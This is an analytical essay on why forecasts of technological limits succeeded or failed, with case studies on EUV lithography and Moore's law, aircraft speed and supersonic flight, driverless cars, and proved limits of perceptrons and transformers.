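Extreme ultraviolet lithography had still not entered mass production in 2016. The first commercial electronics made with it went on sale in 2019, according to VerWey's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (2024). That was 14 years after the 2005 date forecast in 2001, 12 years after the revised date, and about nine years after the 45 nm generation.

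The physical constraints were known from the start. Almost everything absorbs light at 13.5 nm, including air and glass, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors throughout. Each mirror needs about 80 layers of coating and still reflects only around 70% of the light, so less than 3% is left after ten mirrors. SPIE reported in 2008 that most experts thought finer resolution was feasible but wondered whether the light source could ever be bright enough to process 100 wafers an hour. The obstacle was therefore largely cost per chip, and a working prototype in 2001 could not show whether that cost would be low enough.

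VerWey writes that all of today's most advanced AI chips contain semiconductors made with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. As of 2025, only the Dutch company ASML sold the machines, though *Extreme ultraviolet lithography*, an encyclopedia article updated in 2026, cites a Reuters report of a Chinese prototype. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* uses ASML's slow history as its reference case and suggests that commercial Chinese machines will arrive in the late 2030s. Semiconductor Engineering's *EUV's Future Looks Even Brighter* reported in 2025 that ASML was struggling to keep up with orders, and that the cost could confine the technology to a few large manufacturers. In 2026, then, the more pressing constraint on advanced lithography is an input limit, the supply of affordable machines.

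### Predictions that Moore's law would end

Chip makers fit more transistors on a chip mainly by printing them smaller, so each predicted end of optical lithography also threatened Moore's law. Moore came to worry more about money. In 1995 he noted that a piece of production equipment had cost about $12,000 in 1968 and would soon cost $12 million. He also calculated that, at its usual growth rate, the chip industry would make up the entire world economy by the middle of the 21st century. Revenue growth therefore had to slow while costs rose, and he expected finance to control the pace of progress.

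The price of a leading lithography machine kept rising, to more than $40 million in 2010. But that machine could pattern 200 wafer layers an hour, on much larger wafers than in 1968. Moore said in 2003 that he had once thought a million-dollar machine would be prohibitively expensive, but that higher productivity had paid for the higher prices. Cost has had a clearer effect on the number of suppliers. SPIE counted 20 or more makers of lithography machines in the early 1980s and three at the leading edge in 2008.

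In the late 1990s Moore also cited researchers who thought ordinary transistors would stop working properly at about 50 nm, a size the industry was expected to reach around 2017. "So that's the end of Moore's Law!" he said, though he expected a fairly smooth landing. The industry passed 50 nm years before 2017. In 2012, when Intel was making 22 nm chips, Scientific American's *Moore's Law* reported that even optimists, including Moore, foresaw possible trouble in about ten years. In 2022 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, considered the law dead, but Gelsinger, by then head of Intel, disagreed.

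Wikipedia's *Moore's law* says that, according to chip designers, progress has run slightly below the law's pace since about 2010. Single exposures reached their limit at roughly that time, and an article in Semiconductor Digest says the cost of double patterning put the law "on life support". The timing is consistent with that explanation, but power and other difficulties were also slowing chips in the same years. If the article is right, the limit on single exposures delayed progress without stopping it.

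### What a forecaster could have known in 1985

A forecaster in 1985 could have checked whether each number in the resolution formula was set by physics or by the equipment of the time. The NA of 0.167 came from one type of machine and could rise to a maximum of 1 in air. The k1 of 1.0 reflected factory practice at the time and could fall to a minimum of 0.25. Even at the old wavelength of 436 nm, these limits give a resolution of 0.25 × 436/1, or 109 nm, 13 times finer than the predicted limit of 1,440 nm. No real machine reaches both extremes, but with NA and k1 each at 0.5, R would have been 436 nm, less than a third of the predicted limit.

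The assumption about the aperture had also already failed in practice, since machines with larger glass lenses had been on sale for seven years. In 1983 the magazine *High Technology* had complained of "the stubborn refusal of conventional ultraviolet lithography to die".

The heat limit on clock speed is a harder comparison, because it too was still some way off in 1985. Chips then commonly ran on 5 volts, and lowering that to 1 volt would cut switching power 25-fold. A forecaster who expected clock speed to stall within a few years would have been wrong. But most of the room for improvement came from lowering the voltage. Once voltage neared the floor set by leakage, which engineers already knew about, designers could not change anything else enough to keep clock speed growing at the old rate. When lithographers ran out of shorter wavelengths, they could still increase the aperture and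 reduce k1, and then print a layer twice.

This check can show only that physics leaves room for progress. X-rays had far more room than visible light, but chip factories never adopted them. The check's result also depends on when it is made. For Moore's 180 nm in 1995, with 193 nm light and a lens in air, it gives a floor of 48 nm, almost two halvings below that. In 2010 it would have shown almost no room left for a single exposure, and the forecast would have depended on how much chip makers were willing to pay for multiple exposures.

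## Aircraft speed: a limit set by cost and law

How much customers will pay has also limited how fast aircraft fly, although both record-setting aircraft and airliners could physically have gone faster. The official air speed record rose 32-fold between 1910 and 1976, and nobody has broken it in the fifty years since. Airliner speeds levelled off even earlier. Apart from Concorde and its Soviet rival, airliners have cruised at much the same speed since the first jets of the late 1950s.

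### The record since 1910

The table gives the official record at the end of each year listed. It leaves out rocket planes and secret wartime flights.

| Year | Record (km/h) | Multiple of previous row | Aircraft | Engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 110 | | Blériot | Piston |
| 1920 | 313 | 2.9 | Nieuport-Delage 29V | Piston |
| 1930 | 576 | 1.8 | Supermarine S.6 | Piston |
| 1940 | 755 | 1.3 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Piston |
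| 1950 | 1,080 | 1.4 | F-86 Sabre | Turbojet |
| 1960 | 2,456 | 2.3 | F-106 Delta Dart | Turbojet |
| 1970 | 3,332 | 1.4 | YF-12A | Turbojet |
| 1976 | 3,530 | 1.1 | SR-71 Blackbird | Turbojet |

Progress slowed in the 1930s because propellers were nearing a limit. *The Supersonic Transport* (Chatham and Huddle, 1971), a study for the US Congress, explains that the tip of a propeller approaches the speed of sound long before the aircraft does, and then wastes power on turbulence. Engineers generally accepted about 500 mph (800 km/h) as the most a propeller aircraft could reach. They were nearly right, since the fastest piston-engined aircraft in straight and level flight reached 855 km/h in 2017. But the limit applied only to propellers. Turbojets become more efficient as they fly faster, and they have held the speed record since 1945.

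An SR-71 set a speed record of about 3,500 km/h. FAI's *Eldon W. Joersz (USA)*, the entry kept by the international body that ratifies aviation records, lists the aircraft as a turbojet. Scott Alexander's account in Astral Codex Ten gives the right speed but wrongly describes it as the limit of ramjets, which have no compressor. The entry marks the record as retired because the rules have changed, but no later flight has beaten it. In an interview, FAI's *Eldon Joersz* (2016), the pilot recalled that he had to stop accelerating when the engine's compressor reached 427°C, which is an engineering limit of one design. He also recalled that the Air Force set the record during an ordinary training mission, at a time when some people were asking why it still flew such an expensive aircraft.

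Other machines have gone much faster. The X-15 rocket plane reached 7,274 km/h in 1967, and an uncrewed American test vehicle with an air-breathing engine reached 10,870 km/h in 2004. A firmer ceiling is about 28,000 km/h, the speed at which an aircraft would go into orbit, which is three doublings above the SR-71's record. The record had doubled about every 11 years between 1910 and 1960, so physics would have allowed some 33 more years of growth at that rate.

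Airliners never came near the military speeds. *Trends in Commercial Air Transport*, written by Goodmanson and Romberg at Boeing in about 1960, gives average whole-trip speeds of 270 knots (500 km/h) for the DC-7, one of the last piston airliners, and 450 knots (830 km/h) for the Boeing 707 jet. In *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft* (1980), the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment expected the next long-range jets to cruise at up to Mach 0.85, or 85% of the speed of sound. The Boeing 787 cruises at Mach 0.85 today.

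### The supersonic fleets that forecasters expected

Goodmanson and Romberg expected long-range flying to be supersonic within ten years. Their graph of airliner speeds started with the DC-3 of the 1930s, turned steeply upward with the 707, and continued to Mach 2 or Mach 3 in 1970. They said most observers agreed on that date. Some airlines were keen on supersonic airliners too. Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast* quotes Robert Six, the president of Continental Airlines, who told shareholders in 1959 that a supersonic airliner would cost two and a half times as much as a subsonic jet but be more than three times as productive.

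Britain and France agreed to build Concorde in 1962. According to Horwitch, Najeeb Halaby, the head of the American aviation regulator, warned President Kennedy that November that the United States could lose more than 50,000 jobs if Concorde succeeded. The next year, Kennedy committed the country to building a larger and faster aircraft, and Boeing won the contract in 1966. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade body, promised that the aircraft would be twice as productive as a jumbo jet.

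Congress stopped funding the American supersonic airliner in 1971. Concorde began carrying passengers in January 1976, six years after the date in the Boeing paper, and crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours. Only 20 were built, and airlines flew 14 of them. The last retired in 2003, and no supersonic airliner has replaced it.

Forecasts of large supersonic fleets continued after Concorde sold poorly. In *Prospects for Future Long-Range Aircraft*, part of its 1980 study, the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that the world's airlines might have room for 300 to 500 supersonic aircraft, even if the planes flew only over water. The estimate assumed that someone could develop a supersonic aircraft that would cover its costs.

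### Why more speed did not pay

Each increase in speed saves less time than an equal increase before it. At the average trip speeds Goodmanson and Romberg used, the 5,550 km trip from London to New York takes 11.1 hours in a DC-7, 6.7 in a 707, 3.1 at Mach 2 and 2.4 at Mach 3. They saw little point in going beyond Mach 3. But diminishing returns cannot explain why airlines stopped at the 707, because going to Mach 2 would have saved 3.5 hours, almost as much as the 4.4 hours saved by replacing the DC-7.

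As an aircraft approaches Mach 1, the air can no longer move smoothly out of its way and forms shock waves. Creating these takes energy, and the resulting resistance is called wave drag. Goodmanson and Romberg noted that efficiency falls abruptly at this point, so they had little interest in airliners that flew only slightly faster than sound. Designers therefore couldn't raise cruising speed a few per cent at a time, as they had with piston aircraft. They had to go from Mach 0.85 to about Mach 2 in one step, with thin wings, a long narrow body and far more powerful engines. Above Mach 2 they would also have to replace aluminium with steel and titanium.

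The forecasts of the time emphasised productivity, the number of seats multiplied by speed. This was a reasonable guide to some costs, because a faster aircraft makes more trips and so spreads its purchase price over more passengers. But making more trips does not reduce the fuel used on each one. Concorde used about 80 tonnes of fuel between London and New York for about 100 seats, or 800 kg per seat. An early Boeing 747 used about the same amount for about 350 seats, or 230 kg per seat, so Concorde needed about 3.5 times as much fuel per seat.

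Six's figures show how much extra fuel a supersonic airline could have afforded. If the aircraft cost 2.5 times as much as a subsonic jet and did three times the work, its purchase cost per seat-kilometre would be 17% lower. Suppose every other cost except fuel also fell by 17%, and fuel made up $20 of every $100 an airline spent on subsonic flying. The supersonic airline would then spend $67 instead of $80 on everything but fuel. That would leave $33 for fuel, so it could break even if it burned up to 1.67 times as much per seat. If it burned 3.5 times as much, the same travel would cost $137. If fuel prices then doubled, it would cost $207, compared with $120 on the subsonic jet.

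So demand can end a trend before physics does. Passengers liked speed, and airlines bought jets quickly because they were also cheap to run, but few passengers would pay much more to fly even faster. The question of who will pay also applies to AI data centres.

### Sonic booms and the ban

An aircraft flying faster than sound produces shock waves that people on the ground hear as a boom. The boom follows the aircraft throughout the supersonic part of its flight. Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* gives a 1970 estimate that each aircraft of the time would expose a strip 40 to 60 miles wide to the boom.

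In 1964 the regulator, now called the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), tested the public's tolerance of sonic booms by flying supersonic aircraft over Oklahoma City. Residents heard eight booms a day for six months. They made more than 12,000 calls to the agency, mostly to complain, and filed more than 5,000 claims for damage. In a survey, 94% reported rattling walls and windows. The FAA emphasised that 73% said at the end that they could live with eight booms a day indefinitely. But that share had fallen from 91% at the start of the trial, and the share who were more than a little annoyed had risen from 37% to 56%.

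William Shurcliff, a physicist at Harvard, founded a campaign against the American supersonic airliner in 1967. Environmental groups joined him, as did economists who doubted that the aircraft would ever pay for itself. Congress ended the programme in 1971, and the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over the United States in 1973. The industry had given up on flying over land at full speed before the ban. Chatham and Huddle wrote in 1971 of a tacit understanding that the aircraft would go supersonic only over oceans, which they thought would remove part of its economic advantage.

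Cost seems to have mattered more than the ban, though their effects are hard to separate. Without routes over land, manufacturers had to spread development costs over fewer aircraft. But airlines could still fly supersonic across the Atlantic, and only British Airways and Air France, both state-owned at the time, ran Concorde services. If the ban had been the main obstacle, other airlines should have wanted Concorde for their ocean routes.

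### How much a forecaster could have known in 1965

In the Boeing paper, Goodmanson and Romberg observed that, with one exception, every successful new airliner had lowered the cost of carrying a seat one mile. A forecaster could have applied this test to a supersonic airliner, using the engineers' own estimates for the fuel calculation. They also wrote that no American manufacturer could afford to develop the aircraft without government help. According to TIME's *Aviation*, a report from Lyndon Johnson's presidency, the government was paying about 75% of the research cost of $2 million a month. Companies had put their own money into earlier airliners, so a forecaster could have learned something from their reluctance to fund this one.

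The results from Oklahoma City were also available by 1965. They made it unwise to assume overland routes in a sales forecast, though they did not prove that a ban would follow.

Optimists had reasonable grounds, however. Goodmanson and Romberg recalled that airlines had once expected jets to cost more to run than propeller aircraft with turbine engines, until better jet engines removed the difference. They also cited a public agency's 1950 forecast of American air traffic, which actual traffic had doubled after seven years. TIME reported that a Commerce Department analysis of a 150-seat, 1,900 mph airliner was favourable. Nobody in 1965 could have been expected to foresee the 1973 oil crisis.

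So a careful forecaster could have rejected the claim that most long-range flights would be supersonic by 1970. The narrower claim that some airline would fly passengers at Mach 2 by then was much safer, though it came true six years late.

### The attempt to lift the ban

Governments can repeal a law, so a legal limit may disappear without any technical advance. An executive order of June 2025 directed the FAA to repeal the ban by 3 December 2025, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). The agency published a proposal seven months after that deadline. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) proposes to allow supersonic flight over land if the boom's pressure at the ground does not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot. Popular Science's figure for Concorde works out to about 2 pounds per square foot, about 18 times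 the proposed limit.

An aircraft can meet the limit with a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in warm air, so shock waves bend upward as they descend from the cold air at altitude. In still air, they turn back before reaching the ground if the aircraft flies slower than the speed of sound at ground level. Boom Supersonic demonstrated this with its XB-1 test aircraft in February 2025.

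The technique permits only a modest increase in speed. Chatham and Huddle give the speed of sound in miles per hour as

33.5 × √T,

where T is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit above absolute zero. At 60,000 feet, where the air is typically at −70°F, T is 390 and sound travels at about 661 mph. On the ground at 59°F, T is 519 and the speed is 763 mph. The fastest boomless flight is therefore at about 763/661, or Mach 1.15, though wind and weather change the figure. This is 36% faster than Mach 0.85 and would save just over an hour between New York and Los Angeles. It is also in the range that Goodmanson and Romberg dismissed as inefficient.

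NASA is trying to quieten the boom instead. Its X-59 has a long nose and other features meant to keep the shock waves from merging. AVweb's *NASA X-59 Begins Cross-Country Flight to Florida* (2026) reports that the aircraft first flew supersonic in June 2026 and has since reached Mach 1.53. NASA will next measure the noise, then fly the X-59 over selected communities and ask residents what they think. The FAA's proposal would not yet allow such flights if their booms exceeded the 0.11 limit, and the agency does not expect an international standard for quieter booms until 2031.

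The FAA must complete more rules before a supersonic airliner can enter service. It still has to set noise standards for take-off and landing, and it doesn't expect any manufacturer to apply for design approval on the basis of the current proposal alone. It proposed such standards in 1990 and 2020 but completed neither set. Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026) says that the agency aims to finish both the current proposal and the take-off and landing standards by mid-2027. The House of Representatives passed a bill in March 2026 that would require the FAA to allow boomless supersonic flights, but DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight* (2026) reported in July that the Senate had not yet acted.

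The ban may therefore end within a year or two for flights slightly faster than sound. An airline flying a Mach 2 aircraft would still have to fly slower than sound over land or find a quieter design, and it would have to pay for the extra fuel on every route.

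## Driverless cars: a reliability threshold that delayed arrival

Airliners stopped getting faster because few passengers would pay for the extra speed. Driverless cars had eager investors and kept improving throughout the 2010s without hitting a ceiling, yet they reached the public years later than their makers had predicted. A car with nobody at the wheel is useless until its serious failures are extremely rare, and most forecasters misjudged how far away that threshold was.

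Engineers grade driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5. At Level 2, which many new cars offer, a human has to stay ready to take over at any moment. A Level 4 car drives itself without supervision, but only under certain conditions, such as within one part of a city. A Level 5 car could drive itself anywhere. Many forecasts of the 2010s didn't specify whether they meant Level 4 or Level 5.

### The forecasts

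The forecasts below come from company announcements, talks and interviews.

| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Ordinary people will ride in driverless cars within five years | Waymo, the successor to Google's project, opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020 |
| August 2013 | Nissan | Several self-driving models by 2020 | Nissan's 2020 models still needed an attentive driver |
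| September 2015 | Anthony Foxx, US transportation secretary | In use all over the world by 2025 | Paid services, mainly in some American and Chinese cities |
| August 2016 | Ford | Mass-produced robotaxis without steering wheels in 2021 | Ford's partner Argo AI, which was developing the system, closed in 2022 |
| September 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Most Lyft rides driverless by 2021 | Lyft sold its driverless unit in 2021 |
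| November 2017 | General Motors | Large-scale city service in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022, and GM stopped funding them in 2024 |
| November 2017 | Philip Hammond, British chancellor | Driverless cars on British roads by 2021 | Parliament passed the law to allow them in 2024 |
| March 2018 | Waymo | Up to 20,000 more cars by about 2022, enough for a million trips a day | About 4,000 cars and 71,000 trips a day in 2026 |
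| April 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in 2025 |

People remember these forecasts partly because they failed, so the table can't show how often such forecasts come true. At least one insider's forecast was more accurate. Chris Urmson, who then led Google's project, told an audience in March 2016 that the wait would range from three years to thirty depending on the place, because the cars would come first to places with good weather and easy roads. Phoenix has both, and it got its driverless service four years later.

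### Why a good average was not enough

Suppose a developer counts serious failures, meaning mistakes that would injure someone if a safety driver didn't take over. The first prototype has one every 100 miles. The developer can remove the safety driver once the car has only one every million miles. Each tenfold cut in the failure rate takes three years.

| Year | Miles per serious failure | Ten-mile trips without one | Failures per car per year (40,000 miles) |
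|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90% | 400 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 99% | 40 |
| 6 | 10,000 | 99.9% | 4 |
| 9 | 100,000 | 99.99% | 0.4 |
| 12 | 1,000,000 | 99.999% | 0.04 |

A journalist who took 20 of these trips in year 3 would have an 82% chance of seeing nothing go wrong, and might well report that the car was almost ready when it was still nine years away. By year 9 the engineers have cut the failure rate a thousandfold, but the company can't offer driverless rides because the car still fails ten times as often as is acceptable. Measured by the number of driverless rides, there is no progress for twelve years, although the miles per failure rise the whole time in a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

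The time left is

years per tenfold cut × log₁₀(miles per failure needed / miles per failure now).

If the public turns out to demand one failure per ten million miles, arrival slips by another three years. The later cuts may also take longer than the early ones, since the remaining kinds of failure are rarer and the engineers have to drive further to come across them. (AI developers face a milder version of this problem in the gap between the tasks a model completes half the time and those it completes 80% of the time.)

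### The RAND calculation

It is also hard to find out whether a car has passed the threshold. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to prove itself. American roads saw 32,719 deaths in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a driverless car caused deaths at the same rate, F per mile, the chance of its covering n miles without one would be

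(1 − F)ⁿ ≈ e^(−Fn).

Once that chance has fallen to 5%, a developer whose cars have killed nobody can claim with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher than F. This takes

n = −ln(0.05) / F = 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover this distance. Google's test fleet drove 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015, less than 0.5% of it.

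Showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes more driving than showing that it is as safe. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to show that its death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the fleet would have to drive only 3.9 million miles without one to show that it matches the human injury rate.

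A safety researcher objected in a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that the calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Nobody builds such a car without precautions, so the road miles only add to the confidence that developers already have. But the researcher concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on that earlier confidence. Waymo launches without waiting for statistical proof. It relies on what it calls a safety case, a documented argument that the risk is acceptable, and later checks that argument against crash statistics.

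By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly the RAND distance. But the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes two fatal crashes before that date, in San Francisco and Arizona, that involved a Waymo car, though apparently neither was its fault. If both count, the distance needed for 95% confidence rises to about 578 million miles. At its current 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would reach that distance around the start of 2028 if there were no more deaths. Counting every death regardless of fault is harsh on Waymo, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. On the other hand, the national rate includes motorways and country roads, where Waymo has driven very few of its miles.

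### Setbacks and closures

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and failed to predict her path. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Uber's cars had driven only a few million miles by then, whereas American drivers average about one death per 92 million miles, though a single death is too few to establish a rate. Uber suspended its tests for months and sold its self-driving unit in 2020.

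In October 2023, after Cruise had removed its safety drivers, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Apple had cancelled its own car project earlier that year.

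### The expansion since 2020

Waymo added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. Its weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling about every five months. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* extrapolated that trend to a million rides a week by early 2026. Liberal.gr's *Waymo* put the actual figure at 500,000 in March 2026, so the last doubling took 11 months.

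Waymo had more than 4,000 robotaxis in 15 American cities by the autumn of 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. In California, which publishes its own count, the busiest month was September, with 1,528,823 driverless rides, or about 357,000 a week, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo plans to open in Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028.

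The best evidence on safety is about injuries, as the RAND arithmetic would suggest. Waymo's researchers reported in a peer-reviewed 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* that over 56.7 million miles, its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had, and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. According to the company's newer figures, which use the same method, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles up to June 2026, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58.

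IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) is a check from outside the company. Researchers at the institute, which American car insurers fund, read the crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and kept only the crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. In Austin, its crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but the sample was small.

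The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cautions that the study covers years when the cars didn't use freeways without a driver, and that the cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Other critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo replies that the average driver is the right comparison for measuring its effect on road safety today. These objections could shrink the gap, but they are unlikely to account for all of the 81% difference in injury crashes.

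### How late, and for what reasons

The delay depends on what counts as arrival. Ordinary people were able to ride three years later than Brin forecast. GM's first paid service was also three years late, and much smaller than promised. Waymo forecast a million trips a day by about 2022, but it provides 500,000 rides a week, which is 3.8 doublings short. If each doubling takes 11 months, as the last one did, Waymo will reach a million trips a day in the second half of 2029, seven years late.

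Arizona helps separate the technical causes of the early delay from the regulatory ones. The state imposed few conditions on testing from 2015, and in March 2018 it explicitly allowed cars with nobody inside. Any company with a reliable enough car could have opened there straight away. Waymo started a taxi service near Phoenix that December, but with safety drivers, and it didn't open driverless rides to the general public until 2020. So the first three years of delay seem to have been mostly technical.

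Since 2020 the causes have been more mixed. California's regulators suspended Cruise's driverless permits only after one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors later ended the business, citing cost and competition. Some large cities' reluctance to admit Waymo is a clearer case of a political limit, because officials cite traffic disruption and lost jobs, neither of which a lower crash rate would address. Expansion also takes time and money even where a city is willing. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) explains that Waymo first sends cars with human drivers to map the streets and then tests with specialists on board.

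Comparing Waymo's 2018 forecast with its operations in 2026 suggests that commercial factors now matter a good deal. The forecast of a million trips a day from 20,000 cars works out to 50 trips per car. In 2026 Waymo has a fifth as many cars, and each makes about 18 trips a day. Its cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger, which Hubbard considers the more important story behind the record month. Taxis can't avoid some empty driving, but fares from the other rides have to cover its cost.

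### What the cars still cannot do

Many of the original forecasts were about cars that people would own and that would take them anywhere. IIHS states that Level 5 cars do not yet exist, and its president says the safety results show an advantage "on a limited scale". Waymo drives about 200 million miles a year, while Americans drive some 3 trillion, or 15,000 times as many. Waymo's crash statistics come from cities with little snow. Tesla recently moved the closing time of its Austin service from 10 to 11 p.m., and Musk said it could not run later because the cars might hit pets that are hard to see in the dark.

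Rare situations still cause problems. Federal investigators have been examining how Waymo's cars behave around school buses, and in San Francisco the police or fire brigade sometimes have to move stuck cars. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that average crash rates can serve as publicity that plays down such cases. He has a point, since regulators react to individual failures as well as to averages. CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital* reports that California barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026 after a string of incidents, and that the company suspended freeway driving everywhere.

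## Perceptrons and transformers: what a proved limit rules out

Engineers found out how unreliable driverless cars were by driving them, but mathematicians have proved some of the limits in AI research. Such a proof covers only a particular kind of machine working under particular conditions, so it is weaker evidence for a forecast than it may seem. Researchers have got past two well-known limits of this kind by changing the machine or the conditions, in one case after a delay of many years.

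### The perceptron and exclusive-or

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a simple learning machine, in 1957. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight and adds up the results. With two inputs, each 0 or 1, it outputs 1 if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ

and 0 otherwise, where θ is a fixed cut-off. Training adjusts the weights and the cut-off after each mistake. If any settings would get every example right, Rosenblatt's procedure is certain to find some that do. Expectations were high. The New York Times reported in 1958 that the US Navy expected the perceptron to lead to a computer that could walk, talk and reproduce itself.

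Exclusive-or is the function that equals 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A perceptron that computed it would have to satisfy four inequalities, one for each possible pair of inputs:

- (0, 0) must give 0, so 0 ≤ θ.
- (1, 0) must give 1, so w₁ > θ.
- (0, 1) must give 1, so w₂ > θ.
- (1, 1) must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding the second and third inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least as large as θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the fourth inequality, so no weights will work, however long the training lasts.

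In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved much more general results. They studied machines in which a layer of fixed detectors reads an image made of dots and a perceptron combines their weighted outputs. Such a machine can tell whether the number of black dots is odd, which is exclusive-or extended to many inputs, only if at least one detector reads every dot. It can tell whether a figure is in one piece only if it has detectors that read more and more dots as the image grows.

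These theorems apply to machines with one layer of adjustable weights. A network with a second layer can easily compute exclusive-or. One unit fires if x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, which means at least one input is on. Another fires if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, which means both are. A third subtracts the second unit's output from the first's and fires if the result is above 0.5. Researchers already knew in 1969 that layered networks could compute any such function, but they had no good general method for training those networks. Minsky and Papert wrote that they expected the extension to several layers to be sterile, though they described this as an intuitive judgement and called for research to confirm or reject it. Several people had already worked out the method now called backpropagation when it became widely known in 1986. It trained multilayer networks well enough to revive the field.

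Historians give *Perceptrons* a smaller part in the decline of neural network research than the popular story does, in which the book ended funding for more than a decade. Some leading groups had already left the field by the mid-1960s because they could not train several layers, and the American military was mainly funding programs that manipulated symbols. Some research on neural networks also continued through the 1970s. The book probably hastened a decline that had already begun, mostly through Minsky and Papert's guess about networks with several layers, which the theorems did not cover.

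### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

In 1972, Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI research, and published his report the next year. He argued that methods that worked on toy problems would fail on realistic ones because of the combinatorial explosion, the exponential growth in the number of possibilities a program has to consider. The British government then ended its support for AI research at most universities.

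Chess illustrates the argument. A player typically has about 35 legal moves, so looking ahead ten moves (five by each side) means examining 35¹⁰, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁵, lines of play. A computer that checked a million a second would take 87 years. A computer a thousand times faster could look only about two moves further ahead in the same time.

This rules out examining every possibility, but a program doesn't have to do that to choose a move. Programmers already had alpha-beta pruning, a technique that skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice. It always picks a move as good as the full search would. In the best case, it examines only about 105 million lines to look ten moves ahead, which would take the same computer under two minutes. With pruning, special-purpose chips and knowledge supplied by chess players, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. In Go, which has far more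 legal moves, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a leading professional in 2016 by using multilayer neural networks to pick out the moves worth examining.

Lighthill was right that faster computers alone would not be enough. But he underestimated how much of the search a program could avoid, which he could not have worked out from his arithmetic.

### What a transformer can compute

The modern counterpart of the perceptron theorem concerns the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a fixed number of layers (96 in GPT-3) to produce the next token. Each layer processes all the tokens at the same time, so a longer question gives the network more work to do in parallel but no more steps to do in sequence.

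Theorists have proved that a transformer that calculates with limited precision and has to answer at once can perform only a weak class of computations. These are the computations that a fixed number of layers of threshold units could perform, if the number of units grows no faster than some power of the input's length. A threshold unit is a perceptron, so this is a theorem about stacked perceptrons. The class includes adding, multiplying and sorting. It probably excludes tasks in which every step depends on the one before, such as working out the final order of five cups after a very long series of swaps. Most theorists believe that such tasks lie outside the class, but nobody has proved it.

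The companion result concerns a transformer that writes intermediate steps before it answers, known as chain of thought. Each token it writes is fed back as input and passes through all the layers again, so the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the text. If the text can grow as a power of the question's length, a transformer can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that also grows as a power of that length. If only a few steps are allowed, the gain is small. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) cites several such proofs, which together imply that a transformer with unlimited precision and unlimited intermediate steps could do long arithmetic or solve step-by-step puzzles perfectly.

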